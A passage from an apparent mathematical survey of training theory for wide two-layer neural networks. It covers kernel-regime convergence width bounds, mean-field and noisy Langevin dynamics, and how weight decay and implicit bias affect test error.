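When the first layer trains too, the loss is no longer convex. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, handled this with a method that later kernel proofs have largely followed. They take a ReLU network with α = √m, inputs of length 1 and Gaussian starting weights. The output weights stay fixed at random signs, +1 or −1, so all the learning happens in the non-convex part of the problem. Their loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and using this instead of the average only rescales training time.

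They follow the predictions instead of the weights. Write e for the list of the n training errors y_i − f(x_i). Under gradient flow it obeys

de/dt = −H(t) e,

where entry (i, j) of the n-by-n matrix H(t) is x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons that are active on both x_i and x_j. This is the first-layer kernel k_θ, evaluated on the training inputs at the current weights.

If H stayed fixed, its smallest eigenvalue would set the speed of the slowest part of the error. Du and colleagues write λ0 for the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width matrix and prove that it is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. For two inputs at an acute angle φ, the matrix has ½ on the diagonal and cos φ (π − φ)/(2π) off it, so λ0 is the diagonal entry minus the off-diagonal entry. It is 0.333 at 60° and only 0.0029 at 1°. Two nearly identical inputs with different labels are slow to fit because almost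 every change that raises one prediction raises the other.

At finite width H does change, so the proof has to show that it doesn't change much. An entry of H changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some input. A neuron that moves by no more than R can switch for x_i only if θ_j·x_i started within R of zero, and for Gaussian weights this has probability of at most about 0.8R. Adding this up over the n² entries, and allowing for an unlucky draw with probability δ, Du and colleagues find that H keeps a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ0/2 as long as

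R ≤ cδλ0/n²

for a small constant c.

The last step is to bound how far the neurons actually move. While the eigenvalue stays above λ0/2, the squared error |e|² falls at least as fast as exp(−λ0 t). Each neuron's speed is at most √(n/m) |e|, because each of the n examples pulls on it with a force of at most |e_i|/√m. Integrating the speed over all time gives a total distance of at most

2√n |e(0)| / (√m λ0).

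Small movement guarantees fast convergence and fast convergence guarantees small movement, but the argument isn't circular because all the weights start at distance zero from their initial values. If the distance just computed is smaller than R, no neuron can be the first to cross R, so both bounds hold for all training time. This improves on the limit theorem of Jacot and colleagues, which covers only a fixed training time.

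The theorem depends on the labels only through the size of the initial error, so it covers random labels as well as real ones. This agrees with experiments in which networks reached zero training error on random labels, but it also means the proof does not show whether the network has learned anything useful.

### How wide is wide enough

The starting error |e(0)| is typically about √n, or √(n/δ) if one allows for an unlucky draw. Requiring the distance travelled to be below R then gives the width in the theorem of Du and colleagues, which is of order

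n⁶/(λ0⁴ δ³).

For n = 1,000 the numerator is 10¹⁸. The diagonal entries of the limiting matrix are all ½, so λ0 is at most ½ and 1/λ0⁴ is at least 16. Accepting a 10% chance of failure multiplies the result by 1,000. Ignoring the constant factor, the theorem requires about 1.6 × 10²² neurons in the most favourable case, λ0 = ½, and 10²⁹ when λ0 = 0.01.

The proof needs almost all of this width to keep the kernel nearly fixed during training. A width of about (n²/λ0²) ln(n/δ) is enough for H to be close to its limit at the start, which in the same favourable case is 37 million neurons. The full width condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Chizat and colleagues trained 20 neurons to nearly zero loss on 15 points, for which the n⁶ factor in the condition is already more than 11 million. Du and colleagues say that they used only the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof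 clean, and that sharper ones should reduce the width.

E and colleagues extended the proof to networks in which both layers train, with output weights that start at ±β for any β. Their width condition is λ_n⁻⁴ n² δ⁻¹ ln(n²/δ). Despite the explicit factor of n², it again grows at least like n⁶, because they define λ_n as the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix already divided by n, which makes λ_n at most 1/n. The improvement is in δ, as the power of 1/δ falls from 3 to 1, up to a logarithm.

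Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, removed the power of n by changing the task to classification. The labels are +1 or −1, and the loss on an example is ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is small when f(x) has the right sign and a large value. Outputs no longer have to hit exact targets, so the proof doesn't need the smallest eigenvalue. Instead it uses a margin γ. Suppose each possible starting weight vector θ gets a direction v(θ) of length at most 1 in which to move. Then γ is a value that

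y_i × (average of v(θ)·x_i over the neurons active on x_i, counting inactive ones as zero)

reaches or exceeds for every training example. Since a random neuron is active on half of all inputs, γ cannot be more than ½.

The directions v(θ) define a reference network that classifies every training example correctly. Ji and Telgarsky place it at a distance of at most D from the starting weights, where

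D = 4 [√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)] / γ

and ε is the loss they are aiming for. They show that the reference has a loss of at most ε/4 throughout, as measured by the network's linearisation at each step. At step size η, each step then reduces the squared distance to the reference by at least η times the current loss, minus ηε/2. The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot become negative, so the average loss over T steps is at most D²/(ηT) + ε/2. After T = 2D²/(ηε) steps that is ε.

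The neurons' total movement depends on ε only through ln(1/ε). In earlier analyses, the bound on this movement grew with the square root of the number of steps, so the required width grew as a power of 1/ε. The new width requirement is 4096 D²/γ⁶, in which n, 1/δ and 1/ε appear only inside logarithms. If γ stays the same, going from a thousand examples to a million raises the requirement by about a quarter. In the bound of Du and colleagues, the same change multiplies the required width by 10¹⁸, even if λ0 stays the same.

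The table gives widths for n = 1,000 and a total failure probability of 10%. For Ji and Telgarsky the target loss is 0.01.

| Theorem | Most relevant condition | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | λ0 = ½, the largest possible | 1.6 × 10²², times a constant |
| E and colleagues | λ_n = 1/n, their upper limit | 1.6 × 10²⁰, times a constant |
| Ji and Telgarsky | γ = ½, the largest possible | 2 × 10⁹ |
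| Ji and Telgarsky | γ = 0.1 | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | γ = 1/√n ≈ 0.032 | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row matters because γ can be as small as order 1/√n for random labels. The width contains a factor of 1/γ⁸ once D is written out, and this becomes n⁴ for such labels. The margin can be much larger when the label is strongly related to the input. For a noisy version of the exclusive-or problem, where the label depends on whether two input signs agree, it shrinks no faster than 1/ln n. Ji and Telgarsky also prove that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable, because the tangent features separate the classes only if the width grows as a power of 1/γ. Their bound depends on how well the kernel suits the labels, whereas that of Du and colleagues does not involve the labels. However, their number of training steps grows like 1/ε, compared with ln(1/ε) for the squared loss, and is 1.5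 million at γ = ½ and η = 1.

### When training both layers changes nothing

Training reaches a small loss at these widths, but the trained network can end up with no advantage over a simpler model. E and colleagues study a network without a scaling factor, f(x) = Σ a_j σ(θ_j·x), and use one learning rate for all weights. With output weights of size β = 1/√m, this setup is close to the default software settings, under which the output layer dominates the tangent kernel.

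They run gradient flow on the network and, from the same starting weights, on its random-feature model with θ frozen. At the width of their convergence theorem, and for β ≤ 1, the two outputs differ at every input and every time by at most a constant times

(1/λ_n)(1/√m + β + √m β³).

The first layer's contribution to the kernel is proportional to β², and the neurons hardly move, so the two models follow almost the same linear equation. Because the errors in both models shrink exponentially, the small differences between the equations do not accumulate. The gap between the models goes to zero as the width m grows, provided β shrinks faster than m^(−1/6). With β = 1/√m, n = 1,000 and the width the theorem requires, the gap is at most about 10⁻⁶ times a constant.

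In this regime, the proof that a fully trained network reaches zero loss also proves that it computes the same function as a random-feature model. Fixing the output weights, as Du and colleagues do, gives a different function, because the network then fits the data only through the first-layer kernel.

E and colleagues also prove a result for the class of targets described earlier. If the output weights start at order 1/m and there are at least as many neurons as examples, training both layers together brings the training loss to at most a constant times (1/m + 1/(mt) + 1/√n). This requires far fewer than n⁶ neurons, but it applies only to targets that suit the random features, and it does not guarantee zero loss.

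### Mean-field convergence without a rate

In the mean-field limit the neurons move freely, so no argument based on a nearly constant kernel can apply. The basic fact is instead that, when every neuron moves at velocity −∇g, the loss falls at the rate

dL/dt = −∫ |∇g|² dρ.

Training therefore stops only when g is flat wherever there are neurons. A global minimum requires more. Fang and colleagues state that no other distribution may have a lower average of g than ρ does, even one with mass where ρ has none.

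The earlier toy example, in which neurons that start at positive θ never reach the negative side, shows the difference. At the end of training, g is zero for positive θ and −2|θ| for negative θ. Adding a little mass at θ = −1 would therefore lower the loss, but there is no neuron there for the gradient to move.

Chizat and Bach's assumptions rule this out. The first is that the starting distribution covers all directions. The flow is continuous, so at any finite time the neurons still cover all directions, however thinly. The second is that a neuron's output and any penalty scale in the same regular way with the neuron's weights. For ReLU, scaling the weights by s > 0 scales g by s², so the squared size of a neuron, u² + |θ|², changes at the rate −4g. Neurons therefore grow wherever g is negative, and in a direction where g stays equal to −c times the squared size, the squared size grows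 like exp(4ct). If the distribution is not optimal, there is always such a direction, so the flow cannot settle there.

The argument gives no training time because c may be tiny and very few neurons may point the right way. Suppose only neurons within 60° of one direction would grow. In 100 dimensions, a random neuron has about a 5 in 100 million chance of falling inside that cone, so a network of 10,000 neurons almost certainly starts with none there. Neurons may rotate into the cone, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Du and colleagues add that the theorem requires infinite width and that its treatment of ReLU is only formal.

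Neurons that start independent affect one another during training, because each neuron's update depends on the whole network's error. Propagation of chaos is the statement that they stay nearly independent, so that the finite network stays close to its infinite-width limit. The usual proof pairs each real neuron with a hypothetical copy that starts at the same place and follows the infinite-width flow. The distance between the two grows at a rate of at most a constant Λ times itself, plus a sampling error of order 1/√m. Solving this inequality gives a squared output error of the form exp(Λt) poly(d)/m, where poly(d) is some fixed power of d, as Glasgow and Bruna (2026) recount in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*. With Λ = 1, a training time of 20 multiplies the necessary width by about 500 million. If the time to reach loss ε grows as a power of 1/ε,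 this argument requires a width exponential in that power of 1/ε.

### Adding noise

One way to get a rate is to add a little Gaussian noise to every weight at every step, together with weight decay. The infinite-width version of this is called mean-field Langevin dynamics. If ν is the strength of the noise, the neurons then minimise

F(ρ) = L(ρ) + (average weight-decay cost of a neuron) + ν ∫ ρ log ρ.

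The last term is lowest for spread-out distributions, and it makes F strictly convex, so F has exactly one minimiser. Fang and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a wide network to imitate four fixed neurons. Without noise, many of the wide network's neurons ended up with tiny output weights and contributed almost nothing. Adding noise sharply reduced the number of such neurons.

To see where the rate comes from, freeze the current errors and ask where the noisy neurons would settle. The answer is the distribution π proportional to exp(−G/ν), where G is g plus the weight-decay cost. A log-Sobolev inequality with constant c holds for π if every distribution ρ satisfies

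∫ ρ log(ρ/π) ≤ (1/2c) ∫ |∇ log(ρ/π)|² dρ.

The left side is the relative entropy, which measures how far ρ is from π, and the right side measures how strongly the dynamics push ρ towards π. The inequality therefore rules out distributions that are far from π but barely moving.

Three short steps now give the rate. The objective F falls at a speed of ν² times the integral on the right. By the inequality, that speed is at least 2cν² times the relative entropy. And because the loss is convex in ρ, the gap F(ρ) − F* is at most ν times the relative entropy, where F* is the minimum. Together these give

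F(ρ_t) − F* ≤ exp(−2cνt) (F(ρ_0) − F*).

Wang (2026), in *Large-scale concentration and relaxation for mean-field Langevin particle systems*, credits this result to Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki and, independently, to Chizat. The result gives an explicit exponential rate from any reasonable starting distribution, which the earlier theorem for noiseless flow does not.

The guaranteed convergence rate depends on c. Without data, a weight decay penalty of (a/2)(u² + |θ|²) makes π a Gaussian with c = a/ν, and the objective converges like exp(−2at). Data can give π separate peaks. A distribution concentrated on one peak is then nearly stationary, even though it is far from π, because neurons rarely move between peaks. If g varies by at most B over all neuron positions, a standard perturbation bound shows that c is at least exp(−B/ν) times its value without data. For B = 1, this slows the guaranteed convergence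 by a factor of 22,000 at ν = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at ν = 0.05.

Keeping the noise large avoids the slowdown but raises the loss, because F* includes the entropy and weight-decay terms and its minimiser is a blurred version of the best network. Reaching a small loss requires lowering ν, which makes the run time exponential in 1/ν. Glasgow and Bruna describe this as moving the exponential dependence from the width to the run time. This run time is a worst-case estimate, and problems without high barriers may converge much faster.

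### Noisy networks of finite width

For a network of m neurons, the obvious approach is to prove a log-Sobolev inequality for the joint distribution of all the neurons. Wang explains that standard methods then give a constant that shrinks exponentially with m, so the guaranteed convergence rate does too. Earlier work by F. Chen, Ren and Wang avoided this problem when the loss is convex in ρ. It showed that the objective summed over all m neurons decays exponentially to a remainder that does not grow with m, so the remainder per neuron is of order 1/m at all times. Wang's 2026 paper derives the same kind of bound for smooth pairwise interactions without assuming convexity, using only the contraction of the infinite-width dynamics.

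Chen, Nitanda and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression*, trace how the guarantees improved. In 2022 the analyses mostly concerned infinite width. By 2023 and 2024 they covered finitely many neurons and finite steps together, and later work removed the log-Sobolev constant from the error due to finite width. Chen, Nitanda and colleagues extend the method to a two-stage estimation problem from economics, in which one network's training target depends on another network. The upper-level objective in this problem is not convex, but they prove global convergence under a mild extra condition on the regularisation.

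How close finite networks come to the limit is also clearer now. Arnese and Lacker (2026), in *Sharp Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Langevin Dynamics, Control, and Games*, compare k neurons from a network of m with k independent neurons from the limit. The relative entropy between the two is of order k²/m², and this rate cannot be improved in general. For two neurons out of 1,000, that is 4 × 10⁻⁶, times a constant. But the constant grows exponentially with training time, except when the objective is strongly convex along the paths that transport one distribution into another and the neurons interact weakly. (That kind of convexity is much more restrictive than convexity in ρ.)

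*Exponential Ergodicity of Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics by Synchronous Coupling* (Ag Aboubacrine Assadeck, 2026) has similar restrictions. If the confining force on each neuron has strength λ and the interaction has strength at most M, the distance between any two solutions shrinks like exp(−(λ − M)t), provided λ > M. A finite-width bound valid at all times needs roughly λ > 1.5M and one further condition. In a neural network, confinement this strong would usually come from heavy weight decay. The dynamics then converge quickly, but to a compromise in which the penalty outweighs the data, so the result does not guarantee a low training loss.

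### Polynomial cost without noise

Glasgow and Bruna's theorem requires neither noise nor a log-Sobolev inequality. It covers networks f(x) = (1/m) Σ σ(θ_j·x) in which only the first layer trains. Let L_t be the infinite-width network's loss at time t on the full data distribution, minus the loss of the best possible predictor. The theorem assumes that the integral of √L_t over all time is finite, which holds if L_t falls like t^(−c) with c > 2. At such rates, training reaches a loss of ε using numbers of neurons, training examples and gradient steps that are polynomial in d/ε.

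The proof refines the comparison with imaginary twins. Let Δ be the list of distances between the real neurons and their twins. To first order it obeys

dΔ/dt = D_t Δ − H_t Δ + (sampling error of order 1/√m).

The D_t term comes from the curvature of each neuron's own landscape and can amplify differences. Its size is proportional to the remaining errors, so it is at most C√L_t for some constant C. The H_t term describes how neurons affect one another and can only damp differences. Over all of training, the amplification is therefore at most exp(C ∫ √L_t dt), a fixed number, whereas the older argument gave exp(Λt). The threshold of 1/t² comes from this integral, which diverges logarithmically when L_t is exactly 1/t². Glasgow and Bruna still get a weaker polynomial bound in that case.

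But the sampling error keeps pushing the neurons, and individual neurons can drift far from their twins. Along a direction in which H_t has the eigenvalue 0.0001, a constant push of 0.0001 eventually moves a neuron by 1. The squared effect on the output is only 0.0001 × 1² = 0.0001, so the output is off by 0.01. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the difference between the functions that the finite and infinite networks compute, and allow the neurons to separate. They control this difference up to a time of about m^(1/6). After that, the loss of the infinite network is already small, and gradient flow cannot raise the loss of the finite one, so the two functions must stay close.

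If L_t falls like t^(−c), the squared difference between the finite and infinite networks is at most about (Kd/m)^p at all times, where p = min(c/6, 1). The next table applies this bound to a squared difference of 0.01.

| Decay rate c of the loss | Power p | Neurons needed, divided by Kd |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.42 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 100 |

In the stated bound, the factor K is exp(20C′(B + c/(c − 2))), where C′ ≥ 1 measures the smoothness of the problem and B ≥ 1 is a waiting time before the loss starts to fall. K is therefore always more than e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷, and it grows without limit as c approaches 2. As with the kernel theorems, the result is valuable for how the bound scales, not as a recommended width. The waiting time may grow like ln d and still leave the bound polynomial in d, since exp(ln d) = d. This covers some problems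 in which the neurons first have to find the relevant direction.

The 2021 comparison by Fang and colleagues listed bounds on computation for the mean-field model as open, and this partly fills that gap. Explicit bounds now exist for mean-field training with noise, but the run time is usually exponential. Without noise, the bounds are polynomial if the infinite-width loss falls quickly enough, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. Glasgow and Bruna checked this assumption in synthetic experiments, and in many settings the loss fell fast enough when the target distribution of neurons was smooth. They also cite a recent proof of polynomial convergence for infinitely wide ReLU networks, but it requires training to start close to a solution and again assumes that the solution is smooth.

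The condition also restricts the target. If the integral of √L_t is finite, the neurons converge to a limiting distribution whose output equals the best predictor, so the theorem covers only targets that an infinitely wide network can represent exactly.

The proof also requires a smooth activation, such as a smoothed ReLU, and fixed output weights. Glasgow and Bruna expect that it could extend to ordinary ReLU if every θ_j keeps length 1, but when neurons can come arbitrarily close to zero, their gradients become too unstable for the method. They also believe the result holds when the output weights are trained, since the decay condition keeps those weights bounded, but they have not checked all the details.

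## Regularisation and bounds on test error

A wide network can fit its n training examples with many functions, and the test error depends on which one it learns. A penalty on the weights explicitly favours some of these functions over others, and gradient descent does so implicitly even without a penalty.

### What weight decay charges for a neuron

Doubling θ_j and halving u_j leaves the output of a ReLU neuron unchanged but can change its weight decay penalty, u_j² + |θ_j|². Since (|u_j| − |θ_j|)² ≥ 0, the penalty is at least 2|u_j||θ_j|, with equality when |u_j| = |θ_j|. Such rescaling doesn't change the product |u_j||θ_j|, so the penalty is smallest when the two sizes are equal. For example, a neuron with |θ_j| = 4 and u_j = 1 has a penalty of 17, but the same function with both sizes equal to 2 has a penalty of 8.

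Now write c_j = (α/m) u_j |θ_j|, which is the weight that neuron j carries once its θ_j has been rescaled to length 1. The cheapest version of the whole network costs

(2m/α) Σ |c_j|, with j running from 1 to m.

Weight decay on both layers is therefore a penalty on the total absolute weight, Σ |c_j|. A function's variation norm is the smallest value of this sum over all ways of writing the function as a combination of unit-length neurons with coefficients c_j.

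Random-feature models penalise only the output weights. Let τ be the distribution of the frozen θ_j, and write the function as f(x) = ∫ p(θ) σ(θ·x) dτ(θ), where p(θ) is the limit of αu_j. Penalising the squared output weights penalises ∫ p² dτ, and the smallest value of this integral over all p that represent f is the squared RKHS norm. Using ∫ |p| dτ instead gives the variation norm. The average of |p| is at most the square root of the average of p², so the variation norm never exceeds the RKHS norm.

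The two penalties lead to very different solutions. Suppose a model has to output 1 on a single example, where one feature has the value 1 and a hundred others have the value 0.5. The solution with the smallest total absolute weight uses only the first feature, with a weight of 1, because any of the others would need a weight of 2 to produce the same output. The solution with the smallest total squared weight gives the first feature a weight of 1/26 and each of the others 1/52, so the first feature supplies under 4% of the output. Squaring a small weight makes it much smaller, so spreading the weight across all the features keeps the total low.

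Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, notes that fitting n training points with a variation-norm penalty always has a solution with at most n neurons, however many are available. Kernel ridge regression also combines n functions, but these are the similarities to the training points, which are known before fitting. With the variation norm, the neurons have to be found during fitting.

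### A single neuron as the target

The target f(x) = max(0, θ*·x), where θ* has length 1, has variation norm at most 1, because a single neuron with weight 1 represents it.

For the RKHS norm, the weight function p has to approximate a spike at θ*. If the weight is spread evenly over all directions within 30° of θ*, and these have total probability q under τ, then p = 1/q on those directions. ∫ |p| dτ is still 1, but ∫ p² dτ is 1/q. In 100 dimensions with τ uniform, 1/q is more than 10³¹, and this p only gives a blurred version of the neuron. Narrowing the cone sharpens the approximation but makes ∫ p² dτ grow without limit.

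That calculation doesn't exclude another p whose positive and negative parts cancel. Bach rules this out for features distributed uniformly over the sphere by splitting functions into spherical harmonics, the equivalent of Fourier series on a sphere. He first removes the constant and linear parts, which cannot affect whether the norm is finite. The harmonics of degree k then contribute to the squared RKHS norm in proportion to k^(d−1), and the sum over k diverges, so a single ReLU neuron lies outside the kernel space.

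Functions in the space can approximate the neuron to any accuracy, but only if their RKHS norm is allowed to become very large. For a ReLU target and ReLU features (both exponents equal to 1 in Bach's calculation), the best achievable error for functions of RKHS norm B is proportional to B^(−3/d). Halving the error therefore multiplies the necessary norm by 2^(d/3), which is about 1,000 for d = 30 and 10 billion for d = 100.

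### Bounds in n and m

A class of functions overfits easily if it can match random noise. A function of variation norm at most B is a combination of neurons with total weight B, so its correlation with noise is at most B times that of the best single neuron, which is of order 1/√n. Bach uses this to show that, for inputs of length at most 1, the training and test losses of every such function differ by at most

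4GB/√n

on average over training sets, where G is the steepest slope of the loss. For the logistic loss G = 1, so B = 5 and n = 10,000 give 0.2. The width m doesn't appear in the bound, and neither does the number of weights.

The same bound holds for functions of RKHS norm at most B, since their variation norm is no larger. The two penalties differ in how large B has to be for a given target. For inputs whose coordinates are each of order 1, Bach's bounds on the excess test loss, omitting logarithms and constants, are as follows.

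| Target | Variation-norm penalty | RKHS-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of k ReLU neurons | k√d / n^(1/2) | 1 / n^(1/(d+3)) |
| Function of s unknown directions, with bounded slope | √d / n^(1/(s+3)) | 1 / n^(1/(d+3)) |
| Function of all d inputs, with bounded slope | 1 / n^(1/(d+3)) | 1 / n^(1/(d+3)) |

For a target that depends on one unknown direction in 100 dimensions, halving the first bound takes 16 times as many examples, while halving the second takes 2¹⁰³ times as many. When the target has no hidden structure, the two bounds are equally weak. These are upper bounds, so the right-hand column alone doesn't prove that kernels do badly.

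Barron proved a result of that kind in the 1990s (Chen, Long and Wu, 2025, *A duality framework for analyzing random feature and two-layer neural networks*). For functions whose Fourier transform satisfies a certain decay condition, two-layer networks avoid the exponential dependence on d, while linear methods, including random features, do not. Roughly speaking, fixed features have to cover every direction in advance, and the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d.

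The width m affects how closely a network can approximate the target. If the target has variation norm B, drawing m neurons with probabilities proportional to their absolute weights and averaging them gives a mean squared error of order B²/m. E, Ma and Wu combined such an estimate with the bound in n to obtain an excess error of order 1/√n + 1/m for two-layer networks.

Random features match this when the target's RKHS norm is finite. Chen and colleagues also treat larger classes, which require only that the average of |p|^q be finite for some q between 1 and 2, and penalise the same power of the weights. The error due to finite width is then of order m^(−2(q−1)/q), up to logarithms. At q = 1.5, cutting this error by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as many neurons, and at q = 1.1 it takes more than 300,000 times as many. A single ReLU neuron lies outside all of these classes if τ has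 a density.

The same paper shows that the variation norm of a function is the smallest RKHS norm it has under any choice of τ. The two norms are equal when τ is proportional to the absolute weights, because |p| is then constant and its average equals its root mean square. For the single-neuron target, the best τ puts all its mass on θ*. A regularised network therefore behaves like a kernel method whose kernel is learned from the data.

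This flexibility makes learning harder in one respect. Suppose f has norm at most 1 and is zero at every training input. Then f and the zero function give the same noiseless training data, so the size of the largest such f is, up to a constant, the error that no method can avoid. The root-mean-square size of f over test inputs is the largest average of b(x)f(x) over functions b with mean square 1. For each b, this average equals ∫ p(θ) B(θ) dτ, where B(θ) is the average of b(x)σ(θ·x). Since f(x_i) = 0, subtracting any combination Σ c_i σ(θ·x_i) from B leaves the integral unchanged. The size of f is therefore limited by how well the n functions σ(θ·x_i) can approximate B. The relevant approximation error is a mean square over neurons for the RKHS norm, and the error at the worst neuron for the variation norm, because p may be concentrated there.

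Mean-field training with noise instead penalises the relative entropy between ρ and a Gaussian of variance ν/a, with strength ν. Up to a constant, this penalty is the sum of weight decay (a/2)(u² + |θ|²) and entropy of strength ν. For penalties of this type, Aminian, Cohen and Szpruch (2023), in *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors*, work out how far the trained distribution moves when one training example is replaced. Under smoothness and integrability conditions, the gap between test and training loss is of order 1/n on average over training sets, where earlier mean-field bounds gave 1/√n. The average squared gap is also of order 1/n, so on any one training set the gap may still be of order 1/√n. A strong penalty can also make the training loss large even when the gap is small.

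### A distribution that separates the two penalties

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a classification problem on which a regularised network needs far fewer examples than the tangent kernel. Only the first two of the d input coordinates are informative. They are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when the label is −1, all four with equal probability. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs.

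Four ReLU neurons compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which equals the label on every input. Each neuron has one output weight and one first-layer weight of size 1, so the squared weights add up to 8. Rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides the output by 8, which gives a normalised margin (the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) after this rescaling) of ⅛ for every d. Standard bounds limit the test error to about the input length divided by the product of the margin and √n. The inputs have length √(d − 1), so the error is at most of order √(d/n), and a number of examples proportional to d is enough to make it small.

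This argument needs a network whose margin is close to the maximum. Wei and colleagues show that minimising the logistic loss plus very weak weight decay gives such a network. For weights of total squared size S and normalised margin γ, the objective is roughly exp(−γS) + λS. A larger margin achieves the same loss with smaller weights, so the minimiser's margin approaches the maximum as λ goes to zero. Adding neurons never lowers the maximum margin, which stops rising at n + 1 neurons because of the link between weight decay and total absolute weight.

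The lower bound for the tangent kernel applies to every predictor of the form Σ β_i K(x_i, x), with any coefficients β_i. All inputs have the same length, so K depends only on the angle between them, and an informative coordinate changes the inner product by at most 1, while the largest possible inner product is d − 1. For fixed noise coordinates z, the main effects of the two signs cancel when the predictions at (1, 0, z) and (−1, 0, z) are added. The same happens for (0, 1, z) and (0, −1, z), and both sums lie within about Σ|β_i|/d of a common number that depends only on z. A correct classifier would make the first sum positive and the second negative. If the common number is larger in absolute value than that margin, both sums have the same sign and at least one of the four predictions is wrong.

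It remains to show that the common number is usually that large. The kernel contains a quadratic term, (z·z_i)²/d up to a constant, where z_i is the noise in example i. This term depends on the roughly d²/2 products of pairs of noise coordinates. If n is a small enough fraction of d², the n training examples point in nearly independent directions in the space of these products, so their contributions cannot cancel. The common number is then typically at least of order √(Σβ_i²), which is at least Σ|β_i|/√n. This lower bound exceeds Σ|β_i|/d whenever √n is smaller than d, up to constants. With fewer than order d² examples, the tangent kernel therefore misclassifies a constant fraction of inputs, even at infinite width and for any relative weighting of its two parts.

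Wei and colleagues also trained networks on 200 examples in 20 dimensions, labelled by a fixed network of ten neurons, starting from weights with variance 1. The training error reached zero within 50 steps with or without weight decay. Without weight decay, few neurons switched between on and off for any example, a sign of lazy training. With weight decay of 0.0005, the neurons moved much further, and both the margin and the test accuracy were higher.

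### Why weight decay and the tangent kernel conflict

Under the NTK scaling, fitting the data moves each weight by only about 1/√m. Weight decay with penalty λ, acting alone, multiplies every weight by exp(−2λt). By time t = 1/λ it has removed 86% of each starting weight, and the tangent kernel, which is quadratic in the weights, has shrunk to about 2% of its original size. The weights then consist mostly of the part that the gradient of the data loss keeps replenishing, which contains learned features.

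The sum of squared weights is also very large at initialisation, about 7.9 million with m = 10,000 neurons, d = 784 inputs and standard Gaussian weights. At α = 100, the smallest possible sum for a network with variation norm B is only 200B. A minimiser of the penalised loss is therefore usually far from the starting weights.

The linear approximation remains accurate if λ is small enough that 2λt stays below about 1/√m throughout training. For m = 10,000 and t = 100, this means λ is below about 0.00005. A penalty this small barely affects the fit, which depends instead on when training stops.

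The approximation also holds if the penalty is on the distance from the starting weights. The linearised network is linear in the changes to the weights, so the sum of their squares is the squared RKHS norm for the tangent kernel. Training is then kernel ridge regression on the shifted targets y_i − f_start(x_i). This penalty keeps the neurons lazy, and on the distribution of Wei and colleagues, training would still need order d² examples.

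The random-feature and mean-field models do not have this conflict. With weight decay, the objective stays convex in u for random features and in ρ for the mean-field model. Training can still change the features in the mean-field model.

### Which solution training selects without a penalty

With fixed features, the squared loss and output weights that start at zero, gradient descent converges to the solution of kernel regression without a penalty. Each step adds only a combination of the training points' features, so of all the functions that fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest RKHS norm. It therefore regularises the fit even though the loss contains no penalty.

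The logistic loss behaves differently because it never reaches zero. As *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains, scaling up any weights that classify every example correctly brings the loss as close to zero as desired. The weights therefore grow for ever, and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for linear predictors the direction converges to the one with the largest margin. As the weights grow, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and these determine the gradient. The convergence is only logarithmic in the loss, so halving the remaining distance to the largest-margin direction requires roughly squaring the loss, for example from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. Soudry and colleagues suggest this slow convergence as a reason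 why training can keep helping long after the training error is zero.

Their theorem applies directly to random features. Chizat and Bach proved a counterpart for networks that train both layers in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020). At infinite width, if unregularised training converges in direction, the limit has the largest margin among functions of variation norm at most 1. Finding that function is a convex problem, whereas earlier work on finite networks had shown only that the limit is a critical point of a non-convex problem. Very weak weight decay gives the same margin, so unregularised mean-field training should also need only order d examples on the distribution of Wei and colleagues.

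The output scale α affects how soon this happens. For the neurons to move by about 1, the output has to reach about α. At α = 100, the logistic loss would then be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, far below what real training runs reach. Until then, the network follows its tangent kernel and favours a large margin in the RKHS norm.

### Bounds for solutions that training may not find

The variation-norm bounds and the upper bound of Wei and colleagues describe a minimiser of the regularised loss. Kernel ridge regression has weaker guarantees, but they apply to the function one actually obtains, because it computes its minimiser by solving linear equations. There is no such procedure for networks. Bach considers an algorithm that adds one neuron at a time, choosing the θ that best matches the current errors. For ReLU, finding this θ, or even one within a constant factor of the best, is NP-hard, meaning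 that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. He also tried easier convex substitutes, but none preserved the bounds, and he left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can.

NP-hardness concerns the worst possible data, so ordinary training might still do well on typical data. The sample bound also doesn't require an exact minimiser. Wei and colleagues prove that, with a suitably small penalty, a two-layer network whose regularised loss is within a factor of two of the minimum has at least a twentieth of the best margin. The smaller margin changes the sample bound only by a constant factor, but training still has to reach a loss within that factor of two.

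They also prove that a modified gradient flow gets there at infinite width. It continually replaces a small fraction of the neurons with random ones, so that some always point in a direction that lowers the loss, and these grow exponentially. The training time for an error of ε is polynomial in d and 1/ε, but the fraction replaced per unit of time is about exp(−d ln(1/ε)), leaving out a further factor in the exponent. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1 that is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a finite network would need about 10¹⁰⁰ neurons to replace even one per unit of time. Glasgow and Bruna's polynomial bounds on width don't require these replacements, but they assume that the infinite-width loss falls quickly.

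## Exact formulas for the test error of fixed features

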